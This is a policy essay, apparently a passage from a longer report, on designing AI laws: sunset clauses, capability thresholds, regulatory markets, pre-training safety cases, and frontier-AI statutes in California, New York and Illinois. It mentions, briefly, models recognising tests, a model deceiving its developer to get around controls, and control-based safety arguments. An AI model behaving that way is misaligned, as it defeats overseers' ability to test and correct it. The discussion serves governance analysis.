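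Legislators may also renew a law out of habit or fear. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks and set 16 surveillance provisions to expire in 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent.

A good law can also lapse by accident. In September 2025, during a dispute over government funding, Congress let a law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expire. Members of both parties wanted to renew it, but Congress took about six weeks to revive it, and then only temporarily.

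Suppose that in the worked example every bad rule expires after two years, but a quarter of good rules also lapse then. A good rule is then worth 80 on average instead of 100, and the expected value is again +30. A sunset clause therefore helps if repealing bad rules is harder than renewing good ones.

Expiry dates also encourage developers to stall, because a developer that dislikes a rule only has to hold out until it expires and block its renewal. Emergency orders should probably expire within weeks, because officials issue them with little evidence. A lasting duty, such as reporting incidents, is better suited to regular reviews than to an expiry date, because developers need to know that it will still apply next year.

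### What triggers a duty and who sets the details

Since compute thresholds can miss capable models, a legislature could instead tie developers' duties to what their models can do. For example, a developer might have to add security once its model could give expert help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already requires stricter safeguards at higher levels of measured capability. A capability-based rule does not go out of date when developers find training methods that use less compute.

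A capability threshold depends on reliable tests, which are hard to get when systems can recognise a test and developers would rather not find a capability that brings new duties. Compute and capability thresholds work better together, with compute determining who has to run tests and the results determining what else they have to do.

Legislators who do not yet know what to restrict can begin with disclosure. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US Congress required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. The law set no limits on those releases, yet the reported amounts fell by nearly half in about a decade, partly because factories changed how they estimated them. Disclosure also needs readers who can act on it. Neighbours could put pressure on a factory, but few people can judge whether an AI developer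 has tested its models properly for deception.

A legislature can also set a law's aim and leave the technical details to an agency, which can change a threshold in months. This works only if the agency has enough skilled staff and clear powers. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that courts need not defer to a federal agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress would have to spell out what an AI agency may change.

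Industry may also capture the reviews. Developers know more about the technology than officials do and have more to gain from each technical change to the rules than any member of the public, so they will attend every consultation. An agency is less dependent on them if it can run its own tests and has to publish its reasons for each change. But excluding developers altogether would deprive it of their knowledge of how the systems work.

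### Supervised trials and private regulators

In a *regulatory sandbox*, firms test a product on a limited scale while a regulator watches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has run one for financial firms since 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it. This shows that trials help firms, but it doesn't show that they protect customers. A sandbox could suit a medical chatbot that only 500 patients use. It suits a frontier system less well because harm may spread beyond the trial, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

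Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a more ambitious design in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set a goal, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, which they could update without new legislation. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed the goal.

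Developers may, however, choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they sold, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bad ones. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to notice such failures. It could do so when accidents are common, but a lenient regulator and a strict one may have identical records until a rare catastrophe happens.

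An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a partial remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the changes were made together, the experiment does not show how much each one mattered. A judgment about an AI developer's safety work is also harder to recheck than a pollution measurement.

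### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that safety cases should precede major training runs. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides this main claim into narrower claims and gives evidence for each. The timing matters because a system can do damage before its release.

A developer might argue that the new model cannot cause a catastrophe, or that safeguards will contain it even if it tries. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues call the first an argument from inability and the second an argument from control. As models become more capable, the argument from inability stops working. Developers then need stronger safeguards or evidence, which is much harder to provide, that the model would not try to cause harm. The duty therefore becomes more demanding as AI advances, without anyone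 amending the law.

However, a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so it has to predict the model's abilities from smaller or earlier models. The case fails if the prediction is badly wrong. Regulators could require the developer to compare the model's abilities with the prediction at several points during training, and to stop if they far exceed it.

Safety cases have a mixed record in other industries. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But in 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recent safety case. An official review found that case full of errors, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record must be safe. A developer that has already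 bought the chips for a training run will be tempted to assume that the run is safe, so somebody outside the company needs the power to reject its safety case.

### From disclosure to audits in three states

California began by requiring disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers covered by the law, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

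From 2027, a state agency will recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The agency does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which may need review more. Most incidents count only if they kill or injure someone or cause harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable only under that exception.

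The New York legislature's original bill went further, barring developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The state corrected a vague rule before it took effect, but it also dropped the ban on deploying such models.

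As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies from January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. It creates an office that can write rules and add reporting duties without returning to the legislature. This makes the act easier to adapt than SB 53, although the office can add only reporting and publication duties, not limits on development.

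In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to do so. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as part of a wider shift from developers' own reports to independent verification.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), an auditor checks each year whether a large developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own safety plan. The auditor does not have to judge whether the model is safe, so a developer that promises little could pass. Fines in Illinois and New York are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer that just meets the revenue threshold, those amounts are 0.2%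 and 0.6% of annual revenue.

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria for approving *independent verification organisations* that assess AI risks. Developers do not have to use these organisations. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in the necessary expertise, but it also gives the industry a say in who assesses it.

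The second law creates a public register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says that from January 2029, unregistered auditors may not sell or carry out the audits the law covers. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the digest of the final version mentions a ban only during the audit. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year.

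| Law | What it requires | When it applies | How it can be revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Safety plans, risk summaries and incident reports | Since January 2026 | Legislature, after yearly advice on who is covered from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Similar disclosures and faster incident reports | January 2027 | State office can add reporting duties; yearly advice to legislature from 2028 |
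| SB 315, Illinois | Similar disclosures and a yearly audit | Company filings from 2027; plans and audits from 2028 | Legislature, after yearly advice from 2029 |
| SB 813, California | State criteria for approving auditors, whose use is voluntary | Criteria due by January 2028 | State agency regularly revises the criteria |
| AB 1405, California | Registration and independence rules for auditors | January 2029 | State agency can write regulations |

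California and Illinois have each built part of a regulatory market. California will approve auditors but does not require developers to use them, while Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors. Both states let developers pay their auditors but forbid payments that depend on the result. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the developer. Illinois could reduce this problem by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

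### Federal attempts to override state laws

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding these rules, despite pressure to do so. The Trump administration had tried other methods. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an executive order of December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 to treat some state laws as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

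Political pressure can work without that power. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft bill in Congress that would override state AI laws for three years. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, replied that conflicting state rules are especially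 expensive for small companies. A single standard would reduce that expense, but the laws in California, New York and Illinois place their heaviest duties on large developers and share much of their wording.

The three laws also provide for a federal standard. California and New York can let developers follow equivalent federal rules on incident reports instead of the state rules. Illinois can accept federal rules too, but only if they include equivalent audits.

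The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would have barred states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a federal floor instead, which would leave more protective state laws in force. The full text was still unpublished at the end of that month. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may still move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

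A federal floor would let states strengthen a federal rule that was too weak, but not remove one that did harm. If Congress required a test that wasted safety researchers' time, no state could drop it. The floor would therefore need a review clause and an agency with the power to replace a test that had stopped working.
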